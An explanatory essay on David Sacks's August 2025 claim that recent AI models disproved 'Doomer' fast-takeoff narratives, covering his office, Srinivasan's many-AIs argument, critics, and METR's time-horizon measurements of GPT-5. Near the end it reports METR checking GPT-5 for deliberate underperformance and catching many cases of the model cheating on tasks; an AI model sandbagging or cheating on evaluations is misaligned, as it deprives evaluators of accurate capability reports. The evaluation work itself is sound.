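# David Sacks's August 2025 claim that the latest AI models had proved "Doomer narratives" wrong

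## The GPT-5 launch, David Sacks and the terms of the dispute

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency, wrote on the social network X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a mostly pejorative label for people who think that advanced AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Sacks argued that the leading AI models were close to one another in ability and that none was improving itself out of its rivals' reach. Two days earlier OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-5, its most anticipated model in more than two years, and commentators soon linked the post to the release. Other people drew similar conclusions that month, but Sacks was also helping to write the federal government's AI policy.

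The main events fall within three weeks:

- 23 July: President Donald Trump released the AI Action Plan, his administration's programme for AI policy, according to Brownstein's *AI on the Prize*, a law firm's briefing.
- 7 August: OpenAI launched GPT-5.
- 9 August: Sacks published his post, on a Saturday.
- 10 August: the first press coverage appeared in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. The same day a blogger copied out the text in New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) and credited the economist Tyler Cowen for the find. Cowen had already endorsed the post on his own blog, so the endorsement came within about a day.
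- 11 August: Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, took the story to the readers of the business magazine Fortune.

### What OpenAI promised and what it released

GPT-4 had come out in March 2023. Earlier whole-number releases in the series had been large steps, so the name GPT-5 suggested another before anyone had used the model. OpenAI did little to lower expectations. On launch day its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the model to "having a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket", as Fox Business' *Musk jabs at OpenAI, says Grok 4 Heavy 'smarter 2 weeks ago'* reported. He also presented it as a major step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The company made GPT-5 available to all of ChatGPT's 700 million users at once.

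Elon Musk disputed OpenAI's lead within hours. His company xAI had launched Grok 4 on 9 July and called it the most intelligent model in the world. Musk claimed that Grok 4 Heavy, the strongest version, had been smarter two weeks earlier than GPT-5 was at launch. He was selling a competing product and offered no measurements to support the claim. Still, the exchange suggests what the market looked like to Sacks, with several companies able to claim first place in the same month and convince some people.

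GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models under one name. A fast model answered ordinary questions. A slower reasoning model worked through a problem at length before replying, which takes more computing time but tends to give better results in mathematics, programming and other tasks with many steps. A Pro version, for subscribers on the most expensive plan, spent longer still. Software called a router chose between the first two models for each request, whereas ChatGPT users had previously picked a model from a menu. As a result, two people who had both "tried GPT-5" might have had answers from models of quite different strength.

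The loudest complaints were that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, the older model that many people talked to every day, and that its replacement felt cold. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) describes an outcry over the new model's personality, with few complaints about bugs or broken features. Users likened GPT-5 to an overworked secretary, and one wrote on Reddit that they had lost their only friend overnight. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. A 27-year-old day trader profited from the disappointment, making $10,000 in a few hours by betting that Google's Gemini would beat GPT-5 in a popularity contest.

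Altman conceded the point at a dinner with reporters the following week. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he said, and added that the company had learned what it means to change a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day. He also said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. Outsiders could not check that claim at the time, and Altman had reasons to make it, since he was forecasting that OpenAI would soon spend trillions of dollars on data centres. If it was true, GPT-5 was a poor guide to how capable OpenAI's best models were.

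Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* made a different complaint, about the model's name. It argued that OpenAI, which had signalled that bigger models were on the way, should have kept the number five for one of those, and that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released earlier in 2025, could have been called GPT-5 with less confusion. It also argued that using the name for a smaller step had fed a popular story that an AI slowdown was inevitable, and that policymakers would act on this story, giving Sacks as an example.

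So "botched" covered two largely unrelated complaints. Users who missed GPT-4o were unhappy about tone and about losing a product without warning, neither of which shows how capable GPT-5 was. Commentators who spoke of a slowdown were making a claim about capability, and settling that claim requires measurements.

Sacks's post did not mention GPT-5. The full text, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), refers only to "the latest releases of AI models" and, in passing, to a set of open models from OpenAI. Cowen made the connection in his comment below the text, writing that he was "quite pleased with GPT-5" but that it was not evidence for the more extreme scenarios for AI, whether destructive or utopian. Judging only by the dates of the launch and the post, Sacks very likely had GPT-5 in mind.

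### Sacks and his office

Sacks came to AI policy from business. Born in Cape Town in 1972, he moved to Tennessee as a small child, studied economics at Stanford and law at the University of Chicago, and became chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal. He later founded Yammer, a social network for workplaces, which Microsoft bought in 2012 for $1.2 billion, and in 2017 he co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He is more widely known for *All-In*, a business and technology podcast he hosts with three other venture capitalists. In June 2024 he hosted a fundraiser for Trump that raised around $12 million. That December, Trump, then president-elect, picked him for the new post of special adviser for AI and crypto. The press called him the "AI czar", using Washington's usual nickname for an official who oversees one subject across many agencies.

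Sacks had less power than his title suggests. An executive order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) gave him two jobs, both shared with the president's assistants for science and technology and for national security. They had 180 days to write an action plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. They also had to review everything that federal agencies had done under President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump had revoked, and identify anything that hindered the new policy. The order left it to the heads of the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind what the review identified.

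A second order that month made the special adviser a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), the council has at most 24 members, covers only their travel costs, and expires after two years unless the president extends it. It advises the president and cannot make rules.

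Formally, Sacks could draft, review and recommend, but his influence seems to have gone further. Reuters' Nandita Bose wrote that he presided over a loosening of Biden-era limits on AI chip shipments to China. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* credited him with helping to drive a series of policy changes, including a December 2025 order aimed at overriding state AI rules. It is hard to tell from outside how much an adviser contributed to decisions that a president signs, and neither report tries to do so.

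Sacks held the job as a special government employee, a category meant for outside experts who work for the government part of the year while keeping their private careers. The arrangement caused him trouble, partly because of his investments. He sold some technology holdings, including shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in firms with ties to AI, under White House waivers of the usual ethics restrictions. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called these "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis. The holdings are relevant to weighing his views on AI, but they don't determine whether his August argument was sound.

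The other problem was that Sacks, as a special government employee, could work at most 130 days in any twelve months. As Bose explains, the cap applies to days worked, so an appointment announced in December 2024 could run well into 2026. In September 2025, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) announced that she and seven other lawmakers were investigating whether Sacks had exceeded the limit.

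Sacks left the adviser's post on 26 March 2026, telling Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended. An administration official confirmed the departure to the Daily Signal. But a senior adviser to the president told Fox Business that Sacks would remain czar with a broader portfolio, and that "David will always be his crypto and AI czar". The Fox Business statement reads more like a compliment than a description of an office, and the 130-day rule is a good reason to believe that Sacks did leave.

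Sacks kept the co-chairmanship of PCAST. The order of January 2025 had attached that seat to the adviser's office from the start, although several reports presented it as a new appointment. The membership was new. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) records that Trump named the first 13 members on 25 March, nearly all of them current or former heads of large technology companies.

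Journalists have since used different titles for him. Ma (2026), published in June, was headlined *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, but in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* introduced him as the "top Trump adviser on AI" and quoted him calling the fear of AI "a panic". The adviser's post has since gone to Jay Clayton. When Sacks made his claim in August 2025, he held the office in full, and the Action Plan he had helped to write was 17 days old.

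### The terms

The two sides disagree partly because they use a handful of words that have no official definitions.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is now far behind the frontier.

*AGI*, as defined above, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary a good deal. Some require average human performance, others require the level of a strong professional, and some count only work that a person could do at a computer. Two people can therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

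*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research faster, and so on. A *fast takeoff* is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to months. Recursive self-improvement is a process that could happen without the speed of a fast takeoff, as an invented example shows.

Sacks wrote of a leading model "leaving others in the dust", and a hypothetical example shows the sort of event he had in mind. Suppose that on 1 January a company has a model that does AI research as well as its own staff. It runs thousands of copies, which produce a successor in two months. The successor does the same research twice as fast, so the next model takes one month, and the ones after that take two weeks, one week and half a week. By the last days of April the company has gone through five generations, and if the halving could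 continue forever, it could produce any number of generations before May. A rival exactly two months behind reaches the starting model on 1 March and produces its first successor at the start of May. In late April the rival is therefore five generations behind, although it is still two months behind on the calendar.

Changing one number in this example removes the takeoff. If every generation takes two months, because the easy ideas run out or because experiments have to wait for chips, the first company has two successors by the end of April, the rival is about to finish its first, and the gap stays at one generation. AI is still improving AI, but the steps do not get shorter.

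Sacks wrote of a "rapid take-off" *to* AGI, whereas the usual definition, given above, has takeoff begin when AI is at about the human level and end at superintelligence. His sentence ends in "a godlike superintelligence", so he probably meant the whole progression through AGI to superintelligence. The difference matters for dates, because on the usual definition a fast takeoff cannot begin until AGI exists.

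"Doomer" is the loosest of these words. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) used "AI doomer mindset" for the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity, which covers many people who have never predicted extinction. Neither that description nor the stricter one at the head of this section includes speed. Someone can expect AI to end badly over thirty years, or expect a fast takeoff and look forward to it. Sacks tied doom to speed in his second sentence, where he wrote that the doomers' narratives were "predicated on" a rapid take-off.

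## What Sacks claimed and the best case for it

Sacks wrote that "we are seeing the opposite" of a runaway leader. The rest of the post, as Marginal Revolution reproduces it, lists three observations about the models and then five features of the AI industry that he found encouraging.

### The observations against a takeoff

Sacks began by saying that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks". He meant that the best models from different companies were getting similar scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. He named no benchmark and gave no scores.

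He then wrote that the companies kept leapfrogging each other with their latest versions, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take ...". This is the only step of reasoning he spelled out. If a company had achieved a takeoff, no other company could overtake it, so the leapfrogging shows that none had. That was sound as of August 2025, and hardly anyone he was criticising would have disputed it. But saying that the narratives "were wrong", in the past tense, also assumes that a takeoff should have begun by then, or at least left some trace.

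Sacks also said the models were developing "areas of competitive advantage" in personality, modes, coding and mathematics, but he thought the doomers had expected one model to become all-knowing. He probably used "modes" to mean different ways of running a model, such as quick replies and long reasoning.

Leapfrogging adds less to the case than it seems to, because it follows almost automatically from clustering. Suppose three companies have models that score 50, 51 and 52 on some index, and each new release adds five points. If they release in turn, starting with the lowest, they move to 55, 56 and 57, and each release takes the lead. If one company had been 20 points ahead, a rival would have needed five releases to pass it, while the leader released nothing. So clustering and leapfrogging are nearly the same piece of evidence, that the gaps between companies were small compared with the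 gain from a typical release.

Specialisation is a separate matter, since two models with the same average can be good at different things. It is also weaker evidence against a takeoff, because Sacks lists coding as a specialism, and a company that got far ahead in coding would have the most useful tool for building its next model.

Sacks accepted that AI was still progressing. "None of this is to gainsay the progress," he wrote, and he credited the top companies with strong improvement in quality, usability and value for money. He denied only that such improvement called for apocalyptic language. "Oppenheimer has left the building," he joked, referring to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. People who worry about AI often compare its development to that of the bomb.

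### The "Goldilocks" features

Economists use "Goldilocks" to describe growth that is strong without causing inflation, after the nursery tale in which Goldilocks picks the porridge that is neither too hot nor too cold. Sacks didn't say what the two extremes would be for AI. Judging by the rest of the post, "too hot" would be one company getting far ahead of the others, and "too cold" would presumably be a stall in progress.

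Sacks counted five major American companies competing at the frontier but didn't name them. Lichtenberg could not tell which five he meant and listed eight candidates: Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The five were most likely OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, because the other three then relied heavily on outside models or were some way behind. Sacks welcomed the competition partly because it pushes each company to do better, which he thought would help the United States win the AI race. He also thought it spread power around, and quoted the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects a "balance of power" among many combinations of people and AI.

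Sacks also drew a political point from the absence of a monopoly. He most feared "a marriage of corporate and state power". His example was the Twitter Files, internal documents about content moderation that Elon Musk gave to selected journalists after buying Twitter in 2022. Sacks believed they exposed government censorship carried out through a company's "Trust & Safety" department, though others dispute this. He argued that such an arrangement is harder when there are several strong companies. He did not explain why, but presumably officials would have to win over all the companies, and users could leave any company that gave in.

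In this scenario the danger comes from the people who control an AI company and the officials they work with, not from an AI with aims of its own. Someone who fears that kind of AI could therefore accept everything Sacks wrote about the market and still think he had reassured people about the wrong thing.

Sacks predicted a major role for "open source" models, by which he meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He wrote that they offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. Taken literally, that is four to nine times as much capability per dollar (0.8 ÷ 0.2 to 0.9 ÷ 0.1). This ratio is misleading for any job that needs the missing 10–20% of capability, because buying more of a weaker model doesn't make it able to do the job. Sacks gave no source for either range. His interest was partly national, since China had gone "all-in on open source"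 and he wanted more American companies to release open models, as Meta had done and as OpenAI had done that same week.

He also expected many smaller companies to build products for particular trades on top of a few general-purpose models. He said these "agentic applications", programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, would solve "last mile" problems (in the delivery business, the last mile is the final stretch to the customer). A single superintelligence would then not capture all the value. Sacks called this great news for startups, and it would also be good for venture capitalists like him.

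The last feature Sacks described was a division of labour between people and AI. He wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objective function. In machine learning, an objective function is the quantity a model is trained to maximise, but Sacks used the term more loosely to mean goals. He also said that models need context and heavy prompting, and that a person has to check the output and often repeat the process.

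Srinivasan describes this as AI working "middle-to-middle" rather than end-to-end. For example, if a company wants to know why its sales fell in the spring, someone has to decide that the question is worth asking, tell the model which figures to use, check the draft for mistakes, send it back and act on the answer. The AI does the analysis and writing in between. Sacks concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself", and that people would lose their jobs to other people who used AI better. This was a claim about what AI could do in August 2025, and it could become false even if five companies remained closely matched.

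### What he hedged and what he left out

Sacks hedged more than the press coverage of his post suggested. He headed the post with a question, "A BEST CASE SCENARIO FOR AI?" Before listing the Goldilocks features, he wrote that the race was highly dynamic "so this could change", and near the end he repeated that there was no guarantee. He called the role for open models and the spread of specialised applications "likely", so those two points are forecasts.

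The only way he said things could get worse was financial. Investors were pouring money into AI, and the market might shrink to a few companies once that "investment super-cycle" ended. He didn't list a takeoff among the things that might still happen, so he hedged his account of the market but not his verdict on the doomers.

Readers have read things into the post that Sacks did not write. He did not name GPT-5 or mention regulation, and he came closest to AI policy when he complained about "Trust & Safety" and wished for more American open models. He did not say that AGI was impossible or how far away it was. He also did not name any doomers or quote any predictions, which makes it hard to check how many people had held the view he was rejecting.

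According to *David Sacks says the doomsday scenario of AI wiping out jobs is 'overhyped'*, a summary on the news digest Briefly, Sacks argued that AI had progressed more slowly than many people predicted. That is true only of predictions of a rapid takeoff. Lichtenberg wrote that in Sacks's view humanity "remains firmly in the driver's seat", which is a much broader claim than that models need prompts and someone has to check their output.

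### His other remarks that summer

Sacks had already made the argument about jobs in a post on 3 August, four days before GPT-5 launched. ForkLog reported that he called the "AI job loss narrative" overhyped because models still needed people to prompt them and verify their work. He credited Srinivasan and used the same middle-to-middle phrase. The paragraph on jobs in his 9 August post expands on that earlier post.

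Sacks had made a less sweeping claim earlier in the year, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just warned that AI could wipe out up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20%. CNN's Ryan Struyk reported that Sacks disagreed, saying that it is very hard to replace a human job entirely and easier to replace "pieces of it". That still leaves room for a lot of disruption, because a company that automates half of the work of each of its ten employees may decide that it needs fewer people, even though it hasn't fully automated any one job.

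Musk responded to the post of 9 August, and Axios reported that Sacks then added a "mea culpa". Sacks was most likely apologising for the post's length, not for its argument. Axios had just called the post a "600-word broadside", and it greeted the apology with a cheer for "Smart Brevity", the name of its own house style.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of Sacks's most persistent critics, wrote in *GPT-5* (as thezvi) that Sacks had been saying the same thing since he joined the administration and that GPT-5 was only the latest talking point. Sacks's earlier posts about jobs support this chronology, at least for that part of his argument. The chronology is partly in Sacks's favor, because it shows he didn't make up the view to fit a disappointing launch. But if he would have written much the same after a brilliant launch, his post is a poor guide to what GPT-5 in particular showed.

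### The argument at its strongest

Sacks was writing for a social network, and he left out steps that a careful defender would put in. With those steps restored, the argument goes like this:

1. People who expected a fast takeoff held that AI capable of helping with AI research gives its owner a growing lead, because each better model speeds up work on the next.
2. If they were right, the leader's advantage should start to widen once models become useful for research, some time before any of them reaches AGI.
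3. By August 2025 models had improved enormously and were already helping the people who build them, at least with programming.
4. The leader's advantage had not widened. Several companies had models of about equal ability, and the lead kept changing hands.
5. People who expected many strong AIs, with rising costs and human supervision slowing all of them down, would have predicted that result.
6. An observation that is unlikely on one theory and likely on its rival should shift belief towards the rival.

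Therefore the theory of a single runaway leader deserves less credit than it had before, and the prospect of many comparable AIs deserves more.

Sacks described the theory and made the observations about the market. The claims that a widening lead should show up early, and that models were already good enough for it to show, are additions to his argument. Without them, the argument proves only that a takeoff had not happened yet.

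The conclusion is about degrees of belief, and how far they should shift depends on how surprising near-equality was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gave the runaway-leader theory a 20% chance beforehand, and that near-equal models in 2025 had a 30% chance if the theory was true and a 90% chance if it was false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 30/90. The new odds are 1 to 12, a probability of a little under 8%, which is a large drop from a single observation.

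But if people who expected a takeoff also expected the companies to stay level until shortly before it began, the 30% should be more like 85%. The same calculation then gives 19%, so the probability has hardly changed. Critics of Sacks mostly dispute the idea that the lead should widen early.

A defender can also cite Millidge (2026), who gives several reasons to expect many AIs in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*. Returns to intelligence may be sublinear, meaning that doubling an AI's intelligence less than doubles what its owner can achieve with it. Chips and other hardware physically limit how fast anyone can scale up, and the margins between competitors are narrow.

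Millidge agrees that the single-winner picture has historically dominated theoretical writing on AGI, so Sacks was responding to a view people actually held. He also explains why the picture matters. If one AI gains a decisive advantage through rapid self-improvement, its makers have to get its goals right on the first attempt because they won't get another. If there are several AIs and none can overpower the rest, a failure in one of them need not be irreversible.

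That last point is a separate argument, which Sacks took from Srinivasan. It also assumes that comparable AIs will restrain one another.

### Srinivasan, Cowen and Krishnan

Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had been making the case for months. Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* (2025) reproduced an early version in June. On 28 July, twelve days before Sacks's post, Srinivasan discussed the ideas on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. PodRocket's *Balaji Srinivasan* lists one chapter of the episode as "Decentralized AI and the End of Fast Takeoff".

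The passage Sacks quoted is the first of ten thoughts in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, which Srinivasan published under the name balajis. "Monotheistic" AI is a single all-powerful model, and "polytheistic" AI is many strong ones. He argued that because many companies and countries had "converged on similar capabilities", no one AI could turn everybody into "paperclips/pillars of salt". The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and converts the world into them. The pillars of salt come from Genesis, where Lot's wife is turned into one, and fit his theme of an angry single god.

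Srinivasan expects the balance to hold between "human/AI fusions", meaning groups of people using AI. His prediction therefore depends on the middle-to-middle claim. As long as AI needs a person at each end, every strong AI belongs to somebody who wants things, fears retaliation and can bargain. If AI learned to do the work at both ends too, there could still be many strong AIs, but the usual reasons for expecting human rivals to keep each other in check would no longer clearly apply.

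He seems to see this. He ends the June version by saying that everything could change if "self-prompting, self-verifying, and self-replicating AI in the physical world" got going, but that open research questions still stand in the way. That hedge is more useful than any Sacks offered, because others can check whether that has happened.

In the essay, Srinivasan sorts the limits on AI into four kinds. Economically, every request to a model costs money and there are many competitors. Practically, people must prompt and verify. Physically, AI depends on humans to sense what is going on around them and type it in. Mathematically, he says, AI provably can't solve chaotic, turbulent or cryptographic equations. The mathematical limit supports his case least, because the security of most ciphers is a well-tested but unproven assumption, and a machine would not have to break ciphers or predict turbulence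 to do AI research. The other three are facts about present systems, and he grants that someone may overcome them.

Sacks acknowledged that AI can be dangerous. "Killer AI is already here, and it's called drones," he wrote, adding that every country was pursuing it.

Tyler Cowen thought very highly of GPT-5 and still came to the same conclusion as Sacks, so his agreement did not come from disappointment with the model. He had early access to it, and in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025) he called it the best learning tool he had. He found it much better than o3 on the subjects he cares about, and fast even on complex questions about economics and history. He had tried it on Irish coinage disputes of 1724 and the cooking of northern Ghana, though a scholar's questions show little about whether a model can do AI research.

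In his endorsement, Cowen called the replies under Sacks's post "rather unconvincing", but he did not explain why GPT-5 should count against the extreme scenarios. He may have reasoned that even an excellent model can be one more step in a series, and that each such step makes a sudden break look a little less likely. That argument, if it holds, applies to hopes of sudden abundance as well as to fears of disaster.

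The blog New Savanna also thought Sacks made sense, but explained the clustering differently. It argued that all the companies were working in the same region of a much larger space of possible designs and neglecting the rest. If so, the models were alike because their makers had used similar methods, and somebody with a different method might yet pull ahead. The blog called the more distant future "wide-open". It also dismissed the doomers as a straw man, which undercuts Sacks's post, since the post was about how wrong they had been.

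Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further than any of them. In the weeks after the GPT-5 launch, he wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". People often confuse this with Sacks's claim, which was mainly about how AGI will arrive rather than when.

Either Sacks or Krishnan could be right even if the other is wrong. If five companies reach AGI within a few months of each other in 2027 and none then pulls far ahead, Sacks's picture of the industry would have been right, and Krishnan would have been badly wrong to say in 2025 that AGI was not imminent. If no company reaches AGI until 2045, and the first to do so leaves the others behind within weeks, Krishnan would have been right, but the story that Sacks declared wrong would have come true.

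Sacks leaned toward Krishnan's view in one phrase, about AGI being "overhyped", but he gave no date and no argument. Krishnan gave no date either. Few people would have disagreed with him if "imminent" means within six months, but if it means within ten years, he was claiming to have settled a question that deeply divided AI researchers, and one product launch is weak grounds for calling the answer "proven". Different companies' models can be equally capable whether they are all near AGI or far from it. Judging how far away they are requires knowing how fast they were improving.

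## What critics replied, and how fast AI was improving

The most direct reply to Sacks came within days. In *AI #129*, a weekly round-up of AI news, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he no longer knew whom Sacks thought he was talking to. He complained that Sacks was declaring the doomers wrong "because the predicted consequences of things that haven't happened yet, haven't happened yet".

He made the remark in passing while discussing chip sales to China, without spelling out the argument. Presumably, he meant that the lack of a runaway leader tells us little, because people who fear a fast takeoff expect one only once AI can do AI research largely by itself, and no company was known to have such an AI in August 2025. Mowshowitz later made a similar point about people who dismissed imminent AGI, comparing them to someone who hears in November 2019 that a pandemic is likely and calls it a false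 alarm in February 2020 because nobody they know is ill.

Whether this reply works depends on how much research the models of August 2025 could do, and the evidence mostly favours Mowshowitz. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests the capabilities and dangers of new models, evaluated GPT-5 before its release. It later summarised its finding that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through the automation of AI research.

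The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a later METR experiment based on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR gave six AI models a recent record to improve on and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released in the same week as GPT-5, turned out to be noise. Two much newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people put in roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup.

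The contest is a hard test because volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and a model that fails it may still save a researcher hours of programming. But an AI that could run a research programme by itself ought to find some improvement. GPT-5's failure therefore weakens the assumption, in the best version of Sacks's argument, that models were already good enough at research for a leader's advantage to show.

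But if level competition in 2025 doesn't count against a fast takeoff because the trigger hasn't happened yet, critics who use this reply need to say what could count against it before the trigger happens. Otherwise, no evidence could count against the theory until it is too late to matter. Mowshowitz doesn't address this in his one-line reply.

He was less than fair to Sacks again early that September, when he attributed to Sacks and others the idea that everyone's models are about the same and aren't improving. Sacks did say the models were about the same, but his post, as Marginal Revolution copied it, contradicts the idea that they weren't improving.

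### The fear that Washington had misread the launch

Many people thought in August 2025 that AI progress was stalling, and much of the other criticism that month was aimed at that idea. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and Adam Butler said the AI cycle was over for now. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy and didn't think GPT-5 was a failure, found that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure".

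Transformer had argued against this reading in *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, and it returned to the subject a week later in its piece on the botched launch. It argued that the launch was not evidence of a slowdown because GPT-5 was not significantly bigger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a major leap. GPT-5's score on METR's best-known measure also "perfectly fits" the exponential trend of earlier models. Transformer concluded that the worst effect of the botched launch might be to give people like Sacks a false sense of security.

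This only partly rebuts Sacks. He had not said that progress was slow, and Axios had taken his main point to be that one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. A model can be exactly on trend while four rivals are too. Transformer does weaken his claim that AGI was overhyped and his confidence about jobs, because both depend on what AI will soon be able to do. The warning about security is also fair if the danger comes from how capable AI is rather than from one company's lead, because five evenly matched companies could still all be improving quickly.

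Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, developed the same worry at greater length in a post about a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment". TBPN Digest's *GPT-5 is facing a 'reverse DeepSeek moment'* (2025) summarised the post on 19 August. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose reasoning model R1 had caused a panic in January 2025, because many people took it as proof that China had caught up. Mowshowitz thought R1 was a good model but well behind the best. He blamed the panic on a misleading story about how little R1 had cost, an appealing free app and lucky timing.

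He argued that people were making the same mistakes about GPT-5, but in the other direction. They assumed it had cost far more to build than it had. Many judged it by the quick default model instead of the slower reasoning model. They also compared it with o3, which OpenAI had released only months before, and forgot how much of the improvement since GPT-4 had already appeared in models with other names. He feared these mistakes would lead officials to conclude that they could ignore AGI.

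Dean Ball rejected the idea that AI progress had stalled, though he was no opponent of the White House. He had worked there on the AI Action Plan until shortly before, and had thanked Sacks by name when he left. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that models improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than they had from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that people who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 were "fooling themselves".

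Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, joined the debate partly because of an incomplete quotation. The Financial Times had quoted him saying that people would naturally focus more on applications than on AGI, but had at first left out his next sentence, which said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper restored it. Brundage then recorded a six-minute explanation of why people disagree so much about the pace. He argued that models improve steadily at a fixed price and speed. The improvement looks faster among slower reasoning models, faster still among the most expensive versions, and fastest among models that companies have not released, so people who use only free ChatGPT see the least of it.

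By early September the argument had moved to Sriram Krishnan's statement that imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". Prinz, a pseudonymous commentator on X, replied that this conclusion rested on OpenAI's decision to give the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model. Like Transformer, Prinz thought OpenAI could have called o3 GPT-5. Prinz added that OpenAI could also have waited about four months and given the name to the experimental model that had won gold medals at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics.

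Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, called the truth "pretty mundane". He said that, hype and a messy launch aside, GPT-5 was a reasonable improvement, roughly in line with the trend. He thought the trend itself was "pretty nuts" and would radically transform the world if it continued, but that GPT-5 was no reason to change one's mind much in either direction.

Prinz and Miles were answering Krishnan and the general gloom, and their argument is strong against both. A model that lands on a trend can't refute a forecast of AGI based on that trend, but it can't do much to confirm the forecast either. This assumes that GPT-5 was on trend, which depends on the measurements.

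### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure, the time horizon, describes how long a task an AI can complete, where the length is the time a skilled person would need. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long people take over each. It then has an AI attempt the same tasks, and a program marks the results. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and mostly fail at very long ones, so METR fits a smooth curve to the successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

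P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h, the headline time horizon, is the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time.

A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, but it fails half of such tasks, so no one can rely on it to do them. The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in METR's tests, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points fix β at about 0.58. If the curve held further out, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes. METR doesn't publish a 95% figure, and a curve fitted this loosely may well be wrong near its ends,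 but the estimate gives an idea of the gap between the tasks a model can do and the tasks it can be trusted to do.

METR also has to check that a model isn't deliberately doing badly on the tests, which in GPT-5's case would have made its horizon an underestimate. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped show that this was unlikely, and also caught many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model.

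### Whether GPT-5 was on trend

METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 137 minutes. A comment under *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, compares this with METR's results for other 2025 models: 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and 113 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after GPT-5. The commenter adds that GPT-5 might have reached 161 minutes without some spurious failures. So GPT-5 was ahead of its competitors on this measure when it came out, by a modest margin.

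METR had long estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 a little under four months later. The horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 137 for GPT-5, which implies a doubling time of about six and a half months, close to METR's estimate. These measurements would be the same if OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5" and GPT-5 "GPT-5.1".

Two dots don't make a trend, of course, and each of these has a wide margin of error. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's next major programming model, METR gave a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It called that result on-trend as well. With ranges like that, a model would have to be very disappointing before METR could say with confidence that it had fallen off the line. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, which is worth knowing,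 though METR disclosed it.)

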